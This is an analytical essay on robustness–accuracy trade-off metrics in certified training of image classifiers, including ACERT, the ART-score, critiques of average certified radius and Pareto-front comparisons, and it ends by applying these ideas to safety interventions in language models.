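IBP certifies this input only for ε below 0.2, although no change smaller than 0.4 alters the label. This is because IBP bounds the two neurons separately. It compares the lowest correct score, which requires x₁ to be at its minimum, with the highest wrong score, which requires x₁ to be at its maximum, and these can't happen together. An IBP certificate is therefore always valid, but an input without one isn't necessarily vulnerable.

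These errors build up with depth. Each neuron in the example has an interval twice as wide as those of its inputs. If seven layers in a row each doubled the width, the final intervals would be 128 times as wide as the originals, and IBP could certify almost nothing.

Certified training adjusts the weights to keep the intervals narrow enough to be useful. For each image, the program gives every wrong class its highest possible score and the correct class its lowest, then computes the usual classification loss on these scores. IBP can only overestimate the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training can underestimate it by missing the worst alteration. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit IBP to Gowal and colleagues (2019) and note that the leading certified training methods still rely on it, although its bounds are fairly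 loose.

Certified training loses much more accuracy than adversarial training. The TRADES network with a weight of 6 kept a standard accuracy of 84.92% on CIFAR-10 with a similar limit on ε, though it was a much larger network. Certified training must produce networks whose robustness IBP can verify, which rules out robust networks with loose bounds.

### How ACERT works

FastIBP trains every image at the same ε, which rises from zero to the full limit early in training. An image the network barely gets right therefore has to meet the same standard as one it labels easily. Nurlanov and colleagues argue that this restricts the network more than necessary. ACERT instead trains each image at its own certified radius, the largest ε at which IBP can currently certify it. The radius is zero if the network mislabels the unaltered image, and it never exceeds a fixed limit, ε_max.

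To find the radius, ACERT uses the certified margin:

R(ε) = highest wrong score − lowest correct score

IBP certifies an image wherever R is negative, so the radius is the value of ε at which R reaches zero. In the two-neuron example,

R(ε) = (0.1 + 2ε) − (0.9 − 2ε) = 4ε − 0.8

which is zero at ε = 0.2. A real network has no such simple formula, but Nurlanov and colleagues prove that, for the usual activation functions, R changes without jumps and never falls as ε grows. A standard root-finding algorithm, Brent's method, can therefore try a few values of ε and narrow in on the crossing point. It usually reaches high precision in two to four iterations.

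ACERT then computes the worst-case loss at that radius. For a small change to the weights,

change in radius ≈ −(change in R) / (slope of R)

The slope is positive, so lowering R at the current radius increases the radius. In the example the slope is 4, so a training step that lowers R by 0.04 everywhere increases the radius by 0.01, from 0.2 to 0.21. In practice ACERT minimises the classification loss on the worst-case scores, because that loss is easier to optimise than R.

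For an image that the network mislabels, the radius is zero, so the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. ACERT therefore trains the network to label an image correctly before training it to be robust on that image. Results from a simplified version suggest that this accounts for a good part of the improvement. The simplified version skips the root-finding and uses a radius of zero for mislabelled images and the full permitted radius for all others. On CIFAR-10, it raised standard accuracy from FastIBP's 48.94% to 54.35% with no extra training time. Full ACERT with two iterations reached 61.82%.

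The root-finding makes each training step roughly three times slower, but a whole run took 7.2 hours compared with 6.1 for FastIBP. ACERT still needs a schedule that gradually raises the maximum permitted radius. Without one, its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by nearly ten points, while FastIBP's fell by more than fifteen.

### Tracing the curve and computing the score

Both methods can mix ordinary training with robust training:

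total loss = κ × standard loss + (1 − κ) × robust loss

At κ = 1 this is ordinary training, and at κ = 0 training uses only the robust loss. Dividing by κ gives the general weighted loss with λ = (1 − κ)/κ, so a smaller κ makes the intervention stronger. For example, κ = 0.8 gives λ = 0.25, and κ = 0.25 gives λ = 3. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues introduced κ as a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training. Nurlanov and colleagues trained networks at many values of κ to trace a trade-off curve for each method.

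They measured robustness by average certified radius (ACR), which they express as a share of the limit:

ACR = (mean certified radius over the test set) / ε_max

This also equals the average height, between zero and ε_max, of the curve that shows what share of test images IBP can certify at each radius. The ART-score (ART stands for accuracy-robustness tradeoff) is the geometric mean of standard accuracy and ACR:

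ART = √(Acc × ACR)

These are the results for CIFAR-10, where ε_max was 8.8/255. For CROWN-IBP and SABR, two other certified training methods, the team used networks published by the methods' developers.

| Training method | κ | Standard accuracy (%) | ACR (%) | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 91.84 | 0.0002 | 0.14 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0 | 45.40 | 38.59 | 41.84 |
| SABR | 0 | 52.38 | 42.45 | 47.14 |
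| FastIBP | 0 | 48.94 | 41.23 | 44.91 |
| FastIBP | 0.8 | 62.84 | 40.70 | 50.49 |
| ACERT | 0 | 62.21 | 41.80 | 50.96 |
| ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63 | 41.20 | 51.58 |

An ACR of 41.20% means the average certified radius is about 3.6 of the 255 brightness steps. For FastIBP and ACERT, the rows with κ above zero are the settings with the highest ART. Some published scores are lower than the formula gives for the other two columns, by less than 0.1.

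ACERT at κ = 0.25 beats FastIBP at κ = 0.8 on both standard accuracy (by 1.8 points) and ACR (by 0.5 points). The difference in ACR may be due to chance, because these are the best single runs, and the standard deviation across seven runs of ACERT was 0.2 to 0.3 points. Most of the improvement over FastIBP's usual setting comes from tuning κ, which alone raises FastIBP's ART by 5.6 points. Switching to ACERT adds another 1.1. A comparison at κ = 0, the common practice in earlier work, would have put ACERT's gain at six points.

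ACERT's advantage is much larger at higher standard accuracy. Where both methods reach 75% on CIFAR-10, ACERT's ACR is 18% and FastIBP's is 9%. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, ACERT again doubles the ACR, from 7% to 14%, at a standard accuracy of 38%. The highest ART-scores barely reflect this advantage. At 75% accuracy, ACERT's ART-score is 36.7 and FastIBP's is 26.0, both far below their best scores, so choosing κ by ART selects networks from a part of the curve where the two methods are nearly equal. A developer who needs at least 75% accuracy would learn more from comparing the methods at that level.

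Models with similar ACRs can also offer very different guarantees. At a radius of 8/255, a common standard for CIFAR-10, IBP could certify 34.97% of test images for FastIBP at κ = 0, but only 26.61% for ACERT at κ = 0 and 24.41% at κ = 0.25. ACERT reaches a similar ACR by certifying more images at small radii. Nurlanov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but note that FastIBP's figure falls even lower, to 23.71%, when it is tuned to a similar standard accuracy (κ = 0.8). Still, FastIBP at κ = 0 is the better choice for someone who needs protection against changes of 8/255, even though ART ranks it below both versions of ACERT.

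The choice of verifier also affects the comparison. Nurlanov and colleagues computed every radius with IBP, although tighter but slower methods exist. SABR trains on intervals smaller than the full permitted range, so IBP probably underestimates SABR's robustness more than FastIBP's. In the two-neuron example, an exact verifier would double the same network's certified radius from 0.2 to 0.4. Doubling every radius would multiply ART by 1.41, as long as no radius reached the limit.

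The ART-score and these results come from the 2023 workshop paper. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2024) published a later version, *Adaptive Certified Training*, at the ECML PKDD conference. In its abstract, they describe the same approach, calculating each image's radius and training at that radius, and claim better trade-off curves, but they mention neither ART nor average certified radius.

### Does the geometric mean remove the choice of scale?

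Nurlanov and colleagues chose a geometric mean because multiplying every ACR by a constant c leaves the ranking of models unchanged:

√(Acc × c × ACR) = √c × √(Acc × ACR)

Changing the unit of radius, for example from brightness steps to percentages of the limit, multiplies every score by the same factor, so the models keep the same ranking. An arithmetic mean would not guarantee this. The score also never ranks a dominated model above the one that dominates it, because improving one measure without worsening the other cannot lower the score.

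The remaining points in this analysis are deductions from the definitions, not findings that Nurlanov and colleagues report.

Their argument covers a change of units but not a change of ε_max. A different limit also changes where radii are cut off. Suppose that classifier P labels 80% of images correctly, each with a certified radius of 4 brightness steps if there is no limit, and that classifier Q labels 50% correctly, each with a radius of 12 steps:

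| ε_max (brightness steps) | ACR of P (%) | ACR of Q (%) | ART of P | ART of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| 8 | 40 | 50 | 56.6 | 50 |
| 12 | 26.7 | 50 | 46.2 | 50 |

Raising the limit from 4 to 12 divides P's ACR by three but leaves Q's unchanged, because the lower limit had cut off Q's radii. The ranking reverses once the limit passes about 10 steps. In ACERT, ε_max also restricts the radii used during training, so changing it would change both the network and the score. For the same reason, ART-scores from different datasets aren't comparable. Nurlanov and colleagues used a limit of 0.4 for MNIST, 8.8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet.

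### Accuracy counts twice

Mislabelled images have a radius of zero, so ACR already depends on accuracy:

ACR = Acc × r

Here r is the mean radius of the correctly labelled images, as a share of the limit. Substituting this into the formula gives

ART = √(Acc × Acc × r) = Acc × √r

ART is therefore proportional to accuracy but only to the square root of r. For example, a classifier with an accuracy of 50% and an r of 0.64 has an ART of 40. Raising its accuracy by a fifth, to 60%, increases the score to 48, while raising r by a fifth instead increases it only to 43.8.

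This also puts the improvements on CIFAR-10 in a different light. Dividing ACR by standard accuracy gives r:

| Training method | κ | Standard accuracy (%) | r (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastIBP | 0 | 48.94 | 84.2 |
| SABR | 0 | 52.38 | 81.0 |
| FastIBP | 0.8 | 62.84 | 64.8 |
| ACERT | 0 | 62.21 | 67.2 |
| ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63 | 63.7 |

Compared with FastIBP at κ = 0, ACERT at κ = 0.25 labels many more images correctly, but the average certified radius of its correct images is smaller. Some of that difference probably arises because the additional correct images are hard ones with small radii, which lower the average without weakening the protection of any other image. But the certified share at 8/255 fell by 10.6 points, so at least that share of images lost protection at that radius.

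Because r cannot exceed 1, ART cannot exceed standard accuracy. FastIBP at κ = 0 could therefore score at most 48.94, below ACERT's 51.58, even if IBP certified every correct image up to the full limit. ART thus gives accuracy more weight than the robustness of correct answers, although its formula might suggest an even balance. This weighting is defensible, since a guarantee that a label won't change has little value when the label is wrong.

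The relative weight of standard accuracy and ACR also varies along the curve. For small changes, gaining one point of ACR raises ART as much as gaining Acc/ACR points of standard accuracy. That is 1.6 points for ACERT at κ = 0.25, but 4.2 points where accuracy is 75% and ACR is 18%. The score therefore favours models with similar accuracy and ACR, whether or not a user needs that balance.

### A classifier that ignores its input

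A classifier that labels every image "cat" is right on 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. CIFAR-10's test set has this balance. No alteration can change the answer, so every correct image has a certified radius equal to the limit. IBP can verify this if the final layer's weights are all zero, because its intervals then have no width. Accuracy and ACR are both 10%, so ART is

√(10 × 10) = 10

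The ordinary network, which labels 91.84% of images correctly, scores 0.14. ART therefore ranks a classifier that has learned nothing about images far above an accurate one without certificates. The geometric mean causes this, because it approaches zero whenever either measure does. The accurate network would draw level if its r were

(10 / 91.84)² = 0.012

or about a tenth of a brightness step. A certificate that small has almost no practical value, yet it would raise the network's score about seventyfold.

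This doesn't affect the comparison between ACERT and FastIBP, which both score far above 10. It matters more for tasks with fewer or less balanced classes. A constant classifier, which always names the same class, scores 50 on a task with two equally common classes and can score 90 if one class makes up 90% of the test set. Researchers who use ART on such a task should report the constant classifier's score as a baseline.

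### The case against ACR in randomized smoothing

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using ACR for another family of certified defences. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy with a base classifier and returns the most common label. If the base classifier gives that label with probability p, no alteration below a certain overall size (in the ℓ2 norm) can change the result:

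certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

This applies when p is at least 0.5. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. A p of 0.9 gives a radius of 1.28σ, and a p of 0.99 gives 2.33σ. Nobody can observe p exactly, so researchers classify N noisy copies of the input and use a cautious estimate. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ. This maximum grows without limit as N increases.

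A classifier that always gives the same answer has p = 1. Sun and colleagues prove that its ACR can be made as large as one likes by increasing N, although it is wrong about every other class. They compare it with a classifier that has p = 0.9 for the correct label on every input, in a task with two equally common classes and σ = 1:

| Noisy copies per input (N) | ACR of constant classifier | ACR of classifier with p = 0.9 |
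|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as N grows, although neither classifier changes. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always ranks higher. The smoothed version of the other classifier labels every input correctly, but its ACR cannot exceed 1.28.

ACR also increases when a model improves further on easy inputs. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. An input contributes nothing while p is below 0.5, so a training method can increase ACR by favouring easy inputs at the expense of hard ones.

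Sun and colleagues found this pattern in existing methods. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, plain training on noisy images gave an ACR of 0.562 and a standard accuracy of 68.7%. CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR, raised ACR to 0.757 but lowered accuracy to 62.3%. The researchers then modified plain training to test whether neglecting hard inputs could itself raise ACR. They discarded training images on which p was still low after a set period, showed the network easy images more often, and altered the noise on easy images to make them harder.

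With σ = 0.5, the method discarded 20% of the training images and reached an ACR of 0.760, slightly above that of CAT-RS. Standard accuracy fell to 59.3%. With σ = 1, it discarded 42% of the images and raised the best ACR from 0.815 to 0.844. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting achieved 85% to 97% of the ACR gain that the best earlier methods had made over plain training.

This is strong evidence that higher ACR need not mean broader robustness, but it doesn't show that the earlier progress was worthless. The modified method certified more images at large radii. With σ = 0.5, it certified 23.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, compared with 4.8% for plain training. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, but object to a measure that hides what these methods lose on harder images.

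ART would not reliably detect the problem either. Its formula, applied to their CIFAR-10 results, puts CAT-RS ahead of the modified method at σ = 0.5, because the modified method loses more standard accuracy. At σ = 0.25 and σ = 1, the modified method still narrowly comes first.

### Which objections apply to a capped radius

ACERT caps its version of ACR, so a constant classifier can't get an unlimited score. Such a classifier's ACR can't exceed the share of test images in the class it always predicts, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Even with the cap, a classifier can still get some credit for robustness without using its input.

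IBP is deterministic and uses no noisy copies, but its results still depend on ε_max and on how tight the verifier's bounds are. Changing either can change how models rank, even if the networks stay the same. Researchers should therefore compare ACR or ART only between models tested with the same ε_max and verifier.

The bias towards easy inputs is also weaker. IBP doesn't use Φ⁻¹, which makes the radius grow steeply as p approaches 1, and an image that has reached the limit can't add any more. But in an average, large radii on some images can still compensate for failures on others. Suppose one classifier labels half the images correctly and certifies all of those to the limit, while another labels 90% correctly with r = 0.3. Their ART-scores are 50 and 49.3, so the classifier that fails on half the images ranks slightly higher.

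ACERT doesn't appear to exploit this weakness. The smoothing methods raised ACR by certifying more images at large radii while losing standard accuracy, whereas ACERT raised standard accuracy and certified fewer images at 8/255. It also keeps training on mislabelled images, which Sun and colleagues' modified method may discard. Both cases support reporting certified accuracy at several radii. Sun and colleagues recommend this for smoothing when the certification settings are fixed, and note that it is already usual for deterministic methods such as IBP. When the settings vary, they suggest publishing the whole distribution of p, from which others can calculate certified accuracy for any N. For ACERT, reporting several radii would show both the gain at small radii and the loss at 8/255, which ACR averages into a single number.

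## Comparing whole trade-off curves in certified training

The ART-score compares certified training methods using one network from each. In an ICML 2026 paper, Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing single networks is misleading and that researchers should compare whole Pareto fronts. They measure standard accuracy and certified accuracy, the share of test images that a verifier can certify at a fixed radius.

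Published results for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 show how comparing single points can mislead. SABR had a standard accuracy of 79.24% and a certified accuracy of 62.84%. MTL-IBP, a later method, was better on both measures, with 80.11% and 63.24%. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained both methods under equal conditions in *CTBENCH*, and MTL-IBP was again better on both. But when Kaulen and colleagues traced the trade-off curves, SABR was better over much of the range.

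This didn't show up in the earlier comparisons, partly because researchers tuned for different goals. Mao and colleagues aimed for the highest certified accuracy and treated any gain in standard accuracy as a bonus. The developers of MTL-IBP tuned for the sum of certified and standard accuracy. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the tuning goal is missing from most other papers.

### How the search works

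Kaulen and colleagues compared four methods that all rely on interval bound propagation (IBP). Plain IBP is the oldest. CROWN-IBP adds tighter bounds on the network's output, and SABR applies IBP to a small part of the permitted range, around a likely worst case. MTL-IBP minimises

α × certified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

where the certified loss comes from IBP and the adversarial loss from an attack. Each method has 12 to 14 settings to tune. They include the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the radius used in training and the method's own trade-off weight, such as α or κ. The search tunes all of them together:

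1. Train networks at ten random combinations of settings, and measure their standard accuracy and, with a cheap verifier, their certified accuracy.
2. Fit a statistical model for each measure that predicts the result of untried combinations and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Train a network at the combination that should most enlarge the area the front dominates, add the result to the data and repeat, up to 100 networks.
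4. Run the whole search with three random seeds and merge the three fronts.
5. Measure the certified accuracy of the networks on the merged front again with a complete verifier, which can spend up to 1,000 seconds on each image.

If a front has more than five networks, only one from each group of near-identical results goes through the last step. The search also ignores networks below a minimum on either measure. At 2/255 the minimums are 60% for standard accuracy and 40% for certified accuracy.

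The incomplete verifier fails to certify many robust images. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, it certified 51.35% of images, while complete verification certified 63.24%. Among the ten MTL-IBP networks verified both ways at this radius, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.98 at 8/255. The search at 2/255 may therefore have discarded some networks that a complete verifier would have rated highly. However, the search had already selected these ten networks, so they were probably similar in quality, which makes the low correlation less worrying.

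### What the fronts show

The table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy at 2/255. The grid search is by Mao and colleagues, and the last column shows one network from each of the new fronts.

| Method | Earlier papers (%) | Grid search (%) | Joint tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.78 / 59.86 |
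| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 81.96 / 64.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |

Seven of the eight earlier results are worse than the new network for the same method. The exception is the original MTL-IBP result, which the new SABR network beats on both measures. Kaulen and colleagues report the same pattern in nearly all their comparisons. They put CROWN-IBP's gain in standard accuracy over the best earlier results at nearly 6 points. The CROWN-IBP network in the table gains 5.3 points of standard accuracy and 5.9 points of certified accuracy over the original.

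When Kaulen and colleagues merged the four fronts at 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks remained. SABR has the highest standard accuracy, at 83.10% against 81.54% for MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, but only by 64.61% to 64.49%, a difference of 12 of the 10,000 test images. Retraining the same network with another seed changes the results by more than this difference, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points. The evidence that MTL-IBP gives stronger guarantees comes mainly from Tiny ImageNet, where it leads in certified accuracy by 30.67% to 28.86%, although SABR again has the highest standard accuracy.

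At 8/255, all four methods have networks on the joint front. IBP reaches the highest standard accuracy, 62.20%, and its best certified accuracy is 35.35%, 0.4 points below MTL-IBP's. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. Mao and colleagues had already found signs of this on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. In earlier publications, IBP's certified error was 8.2% higher than the best recent method's, but after equal tuning the difference was 2.5%.

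### Varying one weight at a time

Nurlanov and colleagues traced their curves for FastIBP and ACERT by varying κ. A sweep of this kind can understate a method if the other settings suit only one part of the curve. Two MTL-IBP networks on the 8/255 front show how much those settings matter:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy (%) | 55.03 | 51.87 |
| Certified accuracy (%) | 34.72 | 35.74 |
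| α | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Epochs of ordinary training at the start | 0 | 4 |
| Epochs spent raising the radius | 160 | 111 |
| Training radius relative to test radius | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The weight α is almost the same in both networks, so the three-point difference in standard accuracy must come mostly from other settings. Sweeping α alone could not have produced both networks.

Kaulen and colleagues also tested a one-weight sweep, training MTL-IBP at 20 values of α and keeping every other setting at the value the method's developers had chosen. The joint search found networks about as good as the sweep's at 8/255, and some better ones at 2/255. The sweep did fairly well given that it needed only 20 networks and the joint search needed 300, but it started from settings that experts had already tuned for this method and dataset. A sweep could fall much further short for a new method, or for an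 old one that nobody has tuned carefully.

A joint search is also limited by the ranges it covers. The best MTL-IBP networks on Tiny ImageNet have an α of 0.001, the lowest value the search allowed, so searching lower values might have found better ones. Mao and colleagues had tried only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 on this dataset.

### Networks that no weight selects

Even with every other setting tuned, minimising a weighted sum can miss part of a front. Three CROWN-IBP networks on the 2/255 front illustrate this. Suppose a developer picks the one with the highest

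score = w × standard accuracy + (1 − w) × certified accuracy

| w | A (79.49 / 54.13) | B (77.69 / 57.11) | C (76.33 / 60.94) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.8 | 67.4 | 68.6 | C |
| 0.6 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 70.2 | C |
| 0.7 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 71.7 | A |
| 0.8 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 73.3 | A |

B beats A only when w is below 0.62, and beats C only when w is above 0.74. B therefore never wins at any value of w, even though neither A nor C dominates it. On a graph, B lies 0.9 points of certified accuracy below the straight line from A to C. A gap this small could be an accident of three training runs, but the same arithmetic applies to any point below that line.

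*ParetoChat* (2026) calls points like B unsupported. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that each point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights if the achievable results, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set (one without dents). If the set is not convex, parts of the front may be unreachable whatever the weights. When the whole front curves inwards, a weighted sum finds only its two ends (*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, 2024).

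The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights, so its trade-off curve may have dents. In practice the problem may be mild. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization* (2019) acknowledges that weighted sums leave gaps but still considers them an efficient way to get a rough picture of the curve. Training also rarely reaches the exact minimum of its loss, so a sweep may land in a dent by chance.

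### Hypervolume

To compare two fronts with one number, researchers often use hypervolume, the size of the region that a front dominates, measured from a reference point worse than every model on it. With two measures, this region is an area. One draws a rectangle from the reference point to each model and takes the total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. If the models are in order of falling standard accuracy S and rising certified accuracy C, then

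hypervolume = Σ (Sᵢ − s) × (Cᵢ − Cᵢ₋₁)

where (s, c) is the reference point and C₀ = c. The calculation below uses three IBP networks from the 8/255 front, with accuracies of 62.20 / 28.33, 56.87 / 32.83 and 50.98 / 35.35. From the reference point (0, 0), their hypervolume is

62.20 × 28.33 + 56.87 × 4.50 + 50.98 × 2.52 = 2,147

Three MTL-IBP networks from the same experiment, with accuracies of 58.82 / 32.55, 55.03 / 34.72 and 51.87 / 35.74, have a hypervolume of 2,087. IBP therefore looks better from this reference point, but not from two others:

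| Reference point | IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2,147 | 2,087 |
| (40, 25) | 178 | 187 |
| (50.84, 27.59) | 36 | 50 |

The point (40, 25) is the pair of minimum accuracies that Kaulen and colleagues set for their search at this radius. The last reference point follows a rule in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), which places it beyond the front's worst value on each measure by a tenth of the front's range. The front used here is the joint front of the six networks.

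The order reverses because IBP's main advantage is at the high end of standard accuracy, where its most accurate network leads MTL-IBP's by 3.38 points. This lead adds 96 to the area when certified accuracy is measured from zero, because it counts over 28.33 points, but only 11 when measured from 25, because it then counts over 3.33 points. Neither reference point is wrong, but (0, 0) gives most of its weight to certified accuracies so low that the search would have rejected a network that scored them.

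Such a reversal is possible only when each front dominates some area that the other doesn't, because a front that dominates everything the other does has at least as large a hypervolume from any reference point. In practice, fronts often cross. *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) gives a similar example, in which changing the reference point changes the two hypervolumes from 44 and 40 to 48 and 49, reversing the ranking.

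For a single model and a reference point of (0, 0), hypervolume is the product of the two measures. The ART-score is the square root of such a product, so it also uses zero as the baseline for both measures, even when no user would accept a model near zero on either.

### Tuning on the test set

In their main experiments, Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, because earlier work had usually done so. They call this practice clearly problematic. To measure its effect, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, then evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. The fronts tuned on test data dominated the new fronts for all four methods at a perturbation size of 2/255, and almost always did at 8/255.

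Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is less certain because setting images aside may also have left the networks with less training data. Their own main fronts are inflated too. If the scores of 300 equally good networks had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best network would look about 1.4 points better than it is. The real networks differ in quality, so the bias is probably smaller. It could explain much of a one-point gain, but not CROWN-IBP's gain of more than five points.

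Tuning on separate validation data removes this bias but leaves another difficulty. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, show that a model on the validation front may no longer be on the front when tested on new data. Dropping such models after seeing the test results would overstate the hypervolume, because a user might have picked one of them. They therefore compute an optimistic and a pessimistic hypervolume for the models chosen on validation data. In an experiment on credit records, they tuned a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) for precision and recall:

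| Settings tried | Validation hypervolume | Optimistic, test data | Pessimistic, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

The longer search improved the validation result but worsened the pessimistic one. The comparison used a single small dataset, so the size of the gap may not carry over to image classifiers.

### Cost, and choosing one model

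Tracing the four fronts on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about 4,760 hours, according to the times that Kaulen and colleagues publish. Each job ran on one Nvidia H100 GPU, so the same work would keep a single GPU busy for more than six months. Complete verification took 82% of this time:

| Method | Search (hours) | Complete verification (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 96 | 226 |
| CROWN-IBP | 318 | 752 |
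| SABR | 227 | 1,590 |
| MTL-IBP | 237 | 1,315 |

Verification is also the easiest step to shorten. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left mostly the same networks on the front, though with somewhat lower certified accuracies. Kaulen and colleagues say this reduces the time by more than a factor of ten, but in their own examples the reduction is about sixfold for MTL-IBP and sevenfold for SABR. Shortening the search does more harm, since the second 50 trials per seed still increased the hypervolume by 4% for CROWN-IBP at 2/255.

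These networks and images are small, yet on Tiny ImageNet the search for MTL-IBP alone took 1,577 hours. A search with 300 trials is infeasible for filtering a large language model's pretraining data. In such cases, sweeping one weight from a well-tuned starting point may be the best practical option.

A developer also can't tell from a front alone which of its models to use. Feurer and colleagues found that researchers usually choose by combining the measures into one score, looking at a single measure or applying a rule of thumb. Each method reflects a preference about the measures. Of the 12 networks at 8/255 whose settings Kaulen and colleagues list, an MTL-IBP network with 51.87% standard and 35.74% certified accuracy has the highest certified accuracy. Another MTL-IBP network, with 58.82% standard and 32.55% certified accuracy, has the highest sum of the two. A developer who needs at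 least 60% standard accuracy would do best with a CROWN-IBP network that has 61.43% standard and 28.72% certified accuracy.

A single score is reasonable when it reflects what the user wants. If a point of certified accuracy is always worth the same number of points of standard accuracy to a developer, a weighted sum picks the right model from a front, and never picking B is no loss. Few developers trade the two at a fixed rate. Many have a minimum they can't go below, and a rule based on a minimum can select a model in a dent. For example, if a developer needs a standard accuracy of at least 77%, B is the best choice of the three CROWN-IBP networks because it has the highest certified accuracy of those that meet the minimum.

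## One score applied to many cases

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the safety tax on language models back to the accuracy that image classifiers lost in adversarial training. If both are forms of one trade-off, a single score could cover them. The ART-score comes from certified image classification, but its formula takes only two numbers, so anyone can apply it to a language model too, although it is difficult to decide what those numbers should be.

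### The cases side by side

The next table gives one example of each kind of intervention. The refusal example comes from *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, before and after training on the STAR-1 safety data. Safe responses to harmful requests rose from 68.9% to 91.2%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 5.1% to 18.9%. The brackets show the share of the original model's lead over random guessing that each intervention removed, calculated from published figures.

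| Intervention | Strength setting | Robustness measure | Adjacent domain tested? | Loss of benign ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, image classifier | Weight (1/λ) of 6 | Accuracy under attack | No | 10.4 points (12%) |
| ACERT, image classifier | κ of 0.25 | Average certified radius | No | 27.2 points (33%) |
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | α of 1,200 | WMDP accuracy as released | Yes | 1.0 point on MMLU (3%), 26.5 in virology (97%) |
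| TAR for biology, Llama-3-8B | λ_TR of 4 | WMDP accuracy after fine-tuning | No | 12.6 points (30%) |
| Weak Wikipedia filter | Number of topics deleted | Compute penalty on biology | Yes | 7% compute penalty on adjacent subjects, none on general knowledge |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | γ of 27.8 | Reward model's score | No | 2.0 points on DROP (6%) |
| DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B | 1,000 examples | Harmful answers | No | 30.9 points (56%) |
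| STAR-1, Qwen3-8B | Not varied | Safe responses | Yes, with harmless requests that look harmful | 13.9 points more refusals (15%) |

Every intervention here has a strength that a developer can adjust, even if nobody varied it in the experiment. Where researchers tried several strengths, as with TRADES, TAR and DirectRefusal, the stronger settings mostly added less safety for each point of ability lost.

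The losses are much harder to compare. TAR and TRADES led to similar point losses, but Llama lost 12.6 of its 42.3 points above guessing, while the image classifier lost 10.4 of its 85.3. A compute penalty can't be converted into points on either scale. The robustness measures also cover different threats, since TAR's is for a model that someone has deliberately fine-tuned and RMU's is for the model as released. Five of the eight examples have no test of an adjacent domain, so their losses there could be anywhere from zero to a collapse like Zephyr's in virology.

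The survey's definition of the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause is too strong for safety interventions in general. The Wikipedia filter improved general knowledge, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic alignment data to the pretraining mix, reports only a marginal effect on general abilities.

### Ways to combine two measures

Let a be benign ability and r robustness, both on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The last column gives the score for a model with a = 1 and r = 0.1.

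| Score | Formula | Result for a = 1, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w × a + (1 − w) × r | 0.55 at w = 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | √(a × r) | 0.32 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 × a × r / (a + r) | 0.18 |
| Minimum | the smaller of a and r | 0.10 |
| Ability at a fixed safety level | the highest a among models with r of at least r₀ | excluded if r₀ is above 0.1 |

If one model dominates another, none of these scores can rank the dominated model higher, although the minimum and the fixed-level rule can give a tie. The scores' rankings differ only for models on the Pareto front.

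The equal-weight sum and the next three scores belong to one family, the power means:

M_p = ((a^p + r^p) / 2)^(1/p)

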